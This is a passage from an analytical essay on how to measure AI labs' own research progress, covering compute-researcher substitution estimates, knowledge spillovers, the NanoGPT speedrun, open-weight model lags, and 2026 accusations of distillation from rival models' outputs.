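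Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute, and progress can accelerate without more chips as long as φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute holds progress back, and acceleration requires φ alone to exceed 1, which they find fairly implausible.

They estimate σ from labs' spending choices:

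log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so a lab uses about 28% more compute per person when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. The second version also controls for training compute, on the assumption that useful experiments must grow along with the lab's largest models. In that version σ is −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and implies that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

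The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the second version. Once the regression controls for training compute, only the number of staff is left to explain, so the estimate of −0.10 contains no information about how labs changed their experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is fragile too, since it drops to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently.

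### Where the missing spillovers matter

Spillovers are a smaller problem for estimating σ than these data problems are. If outside research adds a fixed amount to a lab's yearly progress, the lab still wants the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for its own research. That mix depends on wages, the price of compute and F, but not on A or the outside contribution. Whitfill and Wu also give each lab its own constant, which removes any lasting difference between labs in how much they rely on others.

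The argument fails if learning from rivals relies more on people than on compute. As the theory of absorptive capacity predicts, a lab might hire researchers partly to read papers and reproduce other labs' results, and so employ more people than its own research requires. If this extra need for staff changed as wages rose, the estimate of σ would be biased.

The danger is much greater for φ and λ, because estimating them requires comparing a lab's progress with its effort, and that progress includes whatever the lab borrowed. Suppose the true λ is 0.5, and a lab gains 0.2 a year from its own research and 0.2 from outside. The lab doubles its effort, which raises its own contribution to 0.28. Meanwhile, the other labs quadruple their effort, which doubles the inflow to 0.4, so the lab's total progress rises from 0.4 to 0.68. An analyst who credits all of it to the lab's own effort would estimate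 λ at 0.77. With φ at 0.3, the true sum of φ and λ is 0.8, which implies that progress without extra compute would slow down, while the estimated sum is 1.07, which implies that it would accelerate.

Even an accurate estimate of λ could mislead. If all labs double their effort together, both halves of this lab's progress grow by 41%, and the analyst correctly finds that λ is 0.5. But if this lab alone then doubles its effort again, only its own half grows, and its total progress rises by about 21%. A forecast that applied the 41% to a single lab with better AI tools would predict about twice the actual gain.

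Catching up distorts φ in the opposite direction. A lab far behind the leader has many proven methods to adopt, and fewer as it gets closer. In the earlier model, where half the gap closes each year, a follower whose own research adds 0.2 gains 0.6 when the gap is 0.8 and 0.4 when the gap is 0.4. Its progress slows as its algorithms improve, just as it would if ideas were getting harder to find. There is no reason to expect this error to cancel the one in λ.

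Whitfill and Wu have not yet estimated φ or λ, though they plan to. DeepSeek and Anthropic both entered the data after OpenAI and DeepMind had been doing research for years, so at least half of the labs in the panel could start from methods others had developed.

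## Evidence from tracing ideas through papers, open weights and imitation

Written records show where some methods came from, which comparing finished models doesn't reveal. The most complete record comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### A contest with a full record

In one contest, entrants all use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it predicts web text to a set accuracy. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Because the hardware stays the same, time is a reasonable stand-in for training compute. By one estimate, nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations, and running them faster contributed only a factor of about 1.1.

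Each record comes with its code and a description, which often cites the paper behind the idea. In spring 2026 an analyst, with help from the AI coding tool Claude Code, sorted the records by where their main idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0-fold | 32% |
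| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold | 14% |

The shares are ratios of logarithms, so the share for imported ideas is log 6.7 ÷ log 31, or 55%. Rounding makes the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

If the contest were a lab, its residual would be 31-fold in 22 months, or about 6.5-fold a year. The contributors' own inventions account for about 1.3-fold a year. Even if all the ideas they adapted count as their own work, more than half of the progress came from outside the contest. An analyst who looked only at the contest would credit the full 6.5-fold to its contributors.

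Importing an idea still takes some work, because someone has to find out which published methods help a model this small. Sometimes it takes little work. For example, one contributor made training about 30% faster, mostly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool.

Like the follower in the earlier gap model, the contestants also drew on a backlog of existing techniques. The first 20 records mostly applied techniques that were already standard in frontier research, and only one was based on a new idea. About a third of the later records were based on new ideas. There were roughly 20 of these inventions in all, and each made training only about 2% faster on average.

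The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Moonshot later used Muon to train Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5. Any compute it saved raised those companies' residuals, although neither had paid for the original research. The analyst classed a technique in record 62 as an invention, but it combines a method from 2017 with ideas from DeepSeek, so even the 1.6-fold gain from inventions includes some outside knowledge.

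These proportions probably don't apply to a frontier lab. Contest entrants publish all their methods, but a frontier lab keeps some of its methods secret, so its own share is likely to be higher. The contest also holds the training data fixed, and its founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the tricks not to work on larger models. The classification depends on one analyst's judgement. The record also leaves out failed attempts, so nobody knows how much effort the successes took.

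Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The analyst judged all four ideas to be imported or adapted, and none to be deep. It is hard to say what would count as an agent's own invention, because the idea may already be in its training data. Any lab that uses AI models for research faces the same difficulty, since those models are trained on much of the published literature.

### Two papers behind most of the gains

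*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* breaks down the field's progress from 2012 to 2023 into individual innovations. In its experiments, researchers changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Two other innovations had much larger effects, and their gains depend on the scale of training.

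The two advances were the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI published a rule in 2020 that favoured larger models. In 2022 DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, showed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

The study estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. The Transformer accounts for 352-fold, the new rule for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the new rule make up 88% of the total. A lab outside Google that went through the whole transition would have a residual of more than a thousandfold from ideas published in two papers.

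The total is a very uncertain extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. When the researchers raised or lowered the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's rates of improvement by a quarter, the total ranged from about 500-fold to 36,000-fold. The two large innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

Part of the gain from DeepMind's rule came from correcting OpenAI's earlier rule, which led labs that followed it to train models that were too large for the amount of text they learned from. If many labs followed it, OpenAI's paper made them less efficient and DeepMind's paper reversed the loss. The spillover models discussed earlier don't allow for such a loss, because they assume that other people's research always helps. The study assumes that developers followed first one rule and then the other, but for many models nobody outside the lab knows which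 rule the developer used.

### Why the same paper is worth more to a larger lab

In the study's experiments, prediction error falls faster with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs. Leaving out the error that no model can avoid, the fitted curves are:

Transformer error ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM error ∝ C^(−0.067)

To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39. A lab with ten times the compute gains about 2.4 times (10^0.39) as much from adopting the same design.

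The study estimates that the innovations of the whole period together give about a 20-fold gain to someone who trains with 10^16 operations and a 3,360-fold gain at the 2023 frontier. The natural logarithms of these gains are 3.0 and 8.1, so if two labs at these scales adopted every method from the same papers, the larger lab's residual would still be 2.7 times as high.

The share of ideas a lab absorbs therefore isn't enough to calculate the inflow, although it was in the two-lab example. When a small lab invents such a method, a larger rival that copies it may gain more than the inventor. The inventor might even abandon the idea because it looks unimpressive in small experiments.

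The experiments also show that a lab would subtract too much from its residual if it tested each borrowed method alone and subtracted all the savings. Its own contribution could even come out negative. Multiplying the separately measured gains from the individual changes gives 21.7-fold, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. In logarithms, the separate measurements overstate the combined gain by about half. Removing all the borrowed methods at once and retraining the model would give a better estimate. The speedrun avoids this problem because each record builds on the one before, although the credit for each idea still depends on the order in which people added it.

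### Designs that passed between labs

Labs with less compute also produce ideas worth copying. Epoch AI names two from DeepSeek, multi-head latent attention (MLA) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). MLA compresses the information a model stores about earlier text, so the model needs less memory to answer. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

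MLA and GRPO have both spread to other Chinese labs. Moonshot built Kimi K2 with MLA and Muon, and Alibaba used GRPO to train its Qwen3 models. Kimi K2 therefore contains at least one major idea from volunteers (Muon) and one from a competitor (MLA). Moonshot's own research also mattered, because its staff had to modify Muon to keep training stable for a much larger model.

GRPO improves what a model can do with a given amount of compute, so its benefit appears in the residual. MLA mainly reduces the resources needed to run the finished model, a benefit that effective compute mostly leaves out. A list of borrowed ideas can therefore include valuable spillovers that explain little of the residual.

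Epoch AI points out that the most notable ideas, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which have a lot of compute. It doubts that smaller labs can copy enough to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. That doubt is stronger because some ideas become more valuable with scale, so the leaders can gain more from them even when every lab has access.

### Imitation from sparse information

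A lab can also imitate a rival that hasn't published its method. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict protein shapes far better than earlier methods. Academics then built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, from a high-level description. According to Epoch AI, they knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer, and roughly how it arrived at a three-dimensional structure. They didn't know its detailed design or how DeepMind had trained it.

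RoseTTAFold came out about seven months after AlphaFold 2, on the same day that DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's full method. On a standard measure of structural accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 operations to train, about half as many as AlphaFold 2. Nobody has measured how much of the accuracy gap would have closed with more compute.

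The speedrun's categories don't fit this case well. The RoseTTAFold team worked out many details themselves, which a classifier might label "invented". But they started with evidence that the approach worked and an outline of how to do it, which presumably saved them many failed experiments. A record of successful methods omits the failures that a team avoided because a rival had already succeeded, so it tends to understate spillovers.

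Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI did not publish its training method when it announced o1, but DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. If both figures are right, DeepSeek used about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek's own research may explain part of the difference, but DeepSeek also knew from the start that this kind of training could work.

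The shortest reported lag comes from a word-of-mouth account, mentioned in Epoch AI's essay, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out more than five months after the announcement. If the account is true, Anthropic spent most of that time turning a working method into a product.

The report would also complicate nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, that the lab adopted large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI. If the report is right, Anthropic understood the basic idea a year earlier, so the delay must have come from something else, such as a shortage of compute or suitable training problems. We can't tell when an idea had its main effect on the residual from the date a lab learned of it or the date of the lab's first product based on it.

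### How far open-weight models trail

Many analysts estimate how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares the date an open model's weights became public with the date a public closed model first matched its score. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, makes a similar comparison for hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. Barry does too, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

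| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity, two recent Chinese models | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
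| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gave four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

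The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may be why the lag is longer on private ones. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on one popular index and about five months behind on Epoch's. The cybersecurity scores are also uncertain, since Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some come from only a few tests.

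All these lags measure how long ago the frontier had the follower's present ability. Reaching today's frontier can take the follower longer. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would need about 11 months from April to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. That forecast may have been too pessimistic, since by November Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the later Claude Fable 5.1 on the index that Raschka uses.

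### Why a lag doesn't measure a spillover

In the earlier gap model, the same lag can come from different amounts of borrowing, so a short lag doesn't establish that open-weight labs learn a lot from closed ones. Suppose the leader gains 0.4 a year and the follower stays 0.4 behind, a lag of one year. The follower could be adding 0.2 a year through its own research and closing half the gap each year, in which case half of its progress comes from the leader. It could also be adding 0.3 and closing a quarter of the gap, in which case only a quarter of its progress does.

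The lag also depends on how fast the frontier moves:

lag in years = log(leader's effective compute ÷ follower's) ÷ yearly growth in log(leader's effective compute)

If the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, and the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the follower is about 11 months behind. If the leader's growth rate doubles in logarithmic terms, to 144-fold a year, the same tenfold gap is a lag of between five and six months. The AI Security Institute found that the cybersecurity lag was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed to 4–7 months. Faster progress at the frontier could explain part of this change even if the trailing labs still had the same fraction of the leader's effective compute.

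A follower can also shorten its lag by buying more chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and some of its progress probably came from its larger size. Researchers need to know how much compute went into each model to separate the effect of compute from that of borrowed ideas.

Epoch AI provides such figures for a few models. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. Moonshot therefore seems to have used its training compute much more efficiently than OpenAI had. But Epoch considers its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the 11-fold difference would combine the effects of Moonshot's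 own research, borrowed methods and any gain from training on rivals' outputs.

Release dates also add noise to the measured lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the public announcement, so a lag based on the announcement could be six weeks too short.

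Even perfect data on timing would not show what the leaders learn from the followers. If a leading closed lab copies a good idea from an open-weight model, the follower's lag grows. So the lag could stay the same for years while a lot of knowledge flowed both ways.

### When labs publish less

Labs have become more selective about what they share. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun making researchers wait six months before publishing generative-AI papers it considered strategic. Some companies have also moved away from open weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but in April 2026 the company released its Muse Spark model without downloadable weights. Alibaba still releases most of its models openly but keeps its best ones closed.

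Some companies have become more open. Baidu, previously committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Amazon published the weights of Ergo in December 2026. But open weights reveal only part of a method. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Another lab can build on such a model and benefit from its data without learning how to assemble similar data for a new one.

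A delay in publishing lowers the follower's residual temporarily, while permanent secrecy lowers it for as long as the secrecy lasts. In the simple two-lab example, the leader's research adds 0.4 a year and the follower absorbs half of it. If the leader starts to hold back every paper for six months, nothing new reaches the follower for half a year. The follower then absorbs 0.1 that year instead of 0.2, and its residual falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The next year older papers arrive at the normal rate and the residual returns to 0.4, but the follower's methods remain about 10% less efficient than they would have been without the delay.

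The effect lasts longer if the leader's research is speeding up. The follower then receives ideas from when the leader was progressing more slowly, so the follower's residual rises later than the leader's. Someone comparing the two labs could conclude that the leader's AI tools gave it a special advantage, when part of the difference came from the delay in publication.

Secrecy also makes it harder to trace ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leaves a factor of 6.5 unaccounted for in an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. The paper suggests several possible sources, including better data and many smaller innovations that it doesn't cover. If labs publish less, such gaps will probably grow. A lab that has to reconstruct a rival's secret method will also record more of the work as its own invention, even when the industry as a whole has learned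 nothing new.

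## Evidence from training on rivals' model outputs

A lab can also gain from a rival's work without learning any of the rival's methods. In distillation, it trains its own model, the student, on the outputs of the rival's model, the teacher.

### Two meanings of distillation

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it knows and then picks one. In the strict sense of distillation, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* traces to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. In the loose sense, which is now the common one, it learns only from the text that the teacher wrote. For each token, training reduces one of these errors:

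strict error = −sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

loose error = −log of student's probability for the token the teacher wrote

Suppose that after "The sky is" the teacher gives "blue" 60%, "grey" 30% and "dark" 10%. A strict student learns all three numbers from one example, while a loose student sees only "blue" and needs many more examples to learn that "grey" is also likely. If the teacher samples its tokens from these probabilities, the loose error equals the strict error on average, so the loose student gets the same information more slowly.

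Strict distillation requires the teacher model's probabilities, which a lab has for its own models and for open-weight ones. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models don't reveal enough of these probabilities. The accusations between labs therefore concern the looser kind of distillation, training on a rival model's outputs.

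### Why this differs from borrowing an idea

A lab that understands an idea such as GRPO can use it in every later training run without further help from the inventor. Distillation instead gives the lab answers from a rival's model, the teacher, to train its own model, the student. The student can learn to solve the teacher's problems even if nobody at its lab knows how the rival trained the teacher, but the lab needs new answers when a better teacher comes out.

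When a lab borrows an idea, an improvement in one lab's methods (A) raises another lab's A, but with distillation, one lab's training compute (C) can also raise another lab's A. Suppose a leading lab doubles its training compute every year and never improves its methods, so its residual doesn't grow. A follower keeps its own compute constant and matches each of the leader's models by distilling it. The follower's effective compute doubles every year, so its measured A doubles too, although neither lab has discovered anything.

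### The teacher's answers as an input

In another hypothetical example, a lab trains a teacher model with standard methods and 10 units of compute. A second lab trains a student model on the teacher's answers and reaches the same capability with 2 units. The second lab's measured efficiency rises 5-fold (10 ÷ 2), but none of that gain comes from its own research. Without the teacher, the same methods and 2 units of compute would have produced a much weaker model.

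Economists would call the teacher's answers an intermediate input, like the data labelling in the earlier example. C leaves them out, which treats them as free even if the second lab paid for access. An analyst can add them to the inputs in several ways. The table assumes that the teacher used 0.1 units to generate the answers.

| What counts as input | Compute | Apparent efficiency |
|---|---|---|
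| Student's own training | 2 | 5 |
| … plus generating the answers | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| … plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| … plus all of the teacher's training | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| Student's own training plus the compute that the answers saved | 10 | 1 |

Which row to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what the second lab can build with its chips can use the 5, as long as a suitable teacher remains available. Adding the compute used to generate the answers hardly changes the figure, because generating them takes little compute compared with training. Counting all of the teacher's training compute makes the student look inefficient, although the first lab would have trained the teacher anyway and has other uses for it. Counting only part of that compute would mean choosing an arbitrary fraction.

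The analyst needs the last row to judge the second lab's own research. Without the answers, the lab would have needed 10 units, so the answers saved it 8. Its own methods are exactly as good as the standard ones. If they had been 25% better, the lab would have needed 8 units without the answers, and the same calculation would give an efficiency of 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25.

Distillation distorts the growth of a residual only when the factor it saves changes. If a lab starts distilling this year and saves a factor of five, its measured efficiency jumps 5-fold this year. If it keeps saving the same factor, its later growth rates are correct. If it loses access to teacher models, its efficiency appears to fall by four-fifths, although its researchers know as much as before.

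### DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models

Some of the best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller open-weight models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the lab fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning afterwards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming tasks (LiveCodeBench).

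| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

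The two versions of Qwen 32B come close to a controlled experiment, because DeepSeek started both from the same base model. The version trained on R1's examples scored 73% on AIME, while the version trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher scored 47%.

The distillation itself took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. By the usual formula, fine-tuning the 32B model took about 2 × 10^21 operations, or one two-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for R1. A lab that counted only the fine-tuning would leave out the compute Alibaba used to train the base model and the compute DeepSeek used to train R1. Generating the examples also took little compute. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data, compared with 142,000 for reinforcement learning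 on R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero, not counting the training of their base model.

The gains were uneven across tests. The smallest student scored 29% on AIME, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, but 34% on the science questions, compared with 50% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. An analyst would therefore calculate a huge residual for this model from its AIME score, but not from its science score. Part of the gain in mathematics also comes from the long chains of reasoning the students learned to write, which use extra compute that C leaves out.

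### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI has tried to express such results as reductions in compute. For the distilled Qwen models, it found a several-fold reduction on GPQA and a reduction of several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because these figures differ so much, Epoch also looked at models tested on a wider range of abilities.

Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and so about a sixth of the compute. Epoch treats this as an upper bound on the savings from distillation, because distillation was only part of the recipe. Epoch also thinks OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models often do worse, though, on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

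In April 2026 Epoch concluded that distillation probably cuts the compute needed several-fold when the student model must keep a broad range of abilities, but doubted that the saving reaches tenfold. Epoch calls its evidence patchy. If the field's methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch's best guess, a three- to five-fold saving equals six to eight months of progress.

Epoch classes R1's student models as strict distillation, but DeepSeek trained them on R1's written outputs, not its probabilities. This makes the result more relevant to what a rival could do, since rivals can usually get only text. However, DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, while OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning from users. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on.

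### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of violating its terms of service by using Claude's outputs to improve their own models. It alleges that they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026).

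| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from technical data about the requests, supported in some cases by other companies' observations. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* collects the figures for all four companies and notes that these figures are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

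OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt, beginning in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and stopped the activity on 28 July. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and says it is unclear whether the rest is related. It published no technical evidence for the attribution. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply.

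Three weeks earlier, China's Ministry of Commerce had rejected similar American allegations, saying that they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). In July, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers thought the claims about Kimi K3 lacked evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

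DeepSeek's paper partly answers the charge that the lab copied OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. After this training, the model scored 22% on AIME, compared with 8% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. A model can therefore learn to reason better without examples from a reasoning model. The experiment doesn't show whether DeepSeek used such examples to train R1.

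### How much the rivals' outputs contributed

Anthropic's accusation is partly about how to interpret the productivity residual. Some observers had taken the Chinese labs' rapid progress as a sign that innovation could overcome American limits on chip exports. Anthropic, which supports those limits, replies that the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security, a legal and policy site, similarly concludes that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which would be true even if distillation contributed only a little.

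*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, goes much further. It describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of six companies' AI strategies, and says it significantly shortens development and lowers costs. If that is right, these companies' residuals are a poor measure of their own research.

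Lambert, writing in Interconnects, is more sceptical about the importance of distillation. He dismisses DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter. He estimates that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and that this would be enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. But he doubts that distillation was crucial even for these two labs, partly because outputs from a strong teacher model sometimes make a student worse, and finding out which ones help is itself a research problem.

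The DeepSeek figure is too large to dismiss on volume alone. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and about 4 billion were enough to give the larger Qwen models trained on R1's outputs most of R1's ability in mathematics. The exchanges may have helped DeepSeek's main models less, because those models are large and have had a lot of reinforcement learning, while even the larger Qwen models were small and had none of their own. Some of the alleged exchanges also concerned grading and political topics.

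Lambert's strongest argument is that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. In the later post, Lambert argues that distillation mainly provides the first examples when a lab moves into a new field, and is becoming less important as labs do more reinforcement learning.

Timing also limits some of the claims. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3. The activity OpenAI reported peaked after Shen's article on Kimi K3 appeared, so most of it could only have helped a later model.

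Neither side has published a comparison of the same large model trained with and without a rival's outputs, which would settle the matter. Counts of exchanges measure what a lab took in, but not how much its model improved. SCSP is worried about distillation but accepts that benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects of distillation from the Chinese labs' own progress. The public evidence makes it plausible that distillation helped MiniMax and Moonshot noticeably, but it doesn't support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of six companies' development.

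### Which residuals to correct, and how

Distillation distorts followers' residuals most, because they have stronger rivals to learn from. The lab with the best model can learn less this way, although it may use weaker models for particular tasks.

Small models make progress hard to measure at every lab. Anthropic says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The same lab then trained both teacher and student, so an account of the whole lab is sound if it counts the teacher's training compute once. But comparing one small model with its predecessor can be badly wrong if it leaves that compute out, as Nvidia's Minitron showed. Even a flagship model may have been trained on the outputs of an unreleased model, since Lambert notes that frontier labs keep some models internal to generate training data.

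American labs also learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's capabilities may have reached Inkling through Kimi. Subtracting Kimi's contribution to Inkling would also remove anything passed on from Claude, but dividing the credit among the earlier labs would be much harder.

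A lab can correct its own residual by training the same student model with and without the teacher's outputs, estimating how much extra compute the student trained without them would need to catch up, and adding that compute to its inputs. Repeating a full-size training run is expensive, so most labs would have to run the test on small models. This could overstate the compute saved for large models if small models benefit more from a teacher. In early experiments, DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve a 7B model's performance on AIME, though it worked well for larger models.

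Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 with an eleventh of the training compute. If distillation cut the compute Moonshot needed by a factor of three to five, Moonshot's own research and borrowed ideas account for the remaining factor of 2.2 to 3.7. If distillation saved nothing, they account for the full factor of 11. Anthropic hasn't said which Moonshot model the alleged exchanges helped to train, so outsiders have little basis for choosing a figure between 2.2 and 11.

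A sudden loss of access could provide better evidence, if the accused labs then slowed down and others didn't. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that such a loss would be a temporary setback for some labs, and worse for independent ones than for large technology companies. But a lab could keep using the answers it already had, or switch to another teacher model. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that each round of distillation gives Chinese developers lasting gains, and a student model can teach the lab's next model. The lab might therefore slow only a little even if distillation had contributed a great deal.

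## Evidence from labs' own records of faster progress

A lab knows how many operations each of its training runs took, how many people worked on it and how its unreleased models score. Outsiders usually have to estimate a closed model's training compute, and they can't test the model until the lab releases it. If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect may also appear inside one lab first, and that lab has commercial reasons to keep it secret. An industry average would dilute the effect, and the frontier series wouldn't show it until that lab took the lead.

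A lab's own records are therefore the best place to look for a speed-up, but they are less useful for explaining one, because a lab that carefully tracks its compute and staff doesn't necessarily record where its ideas came from.

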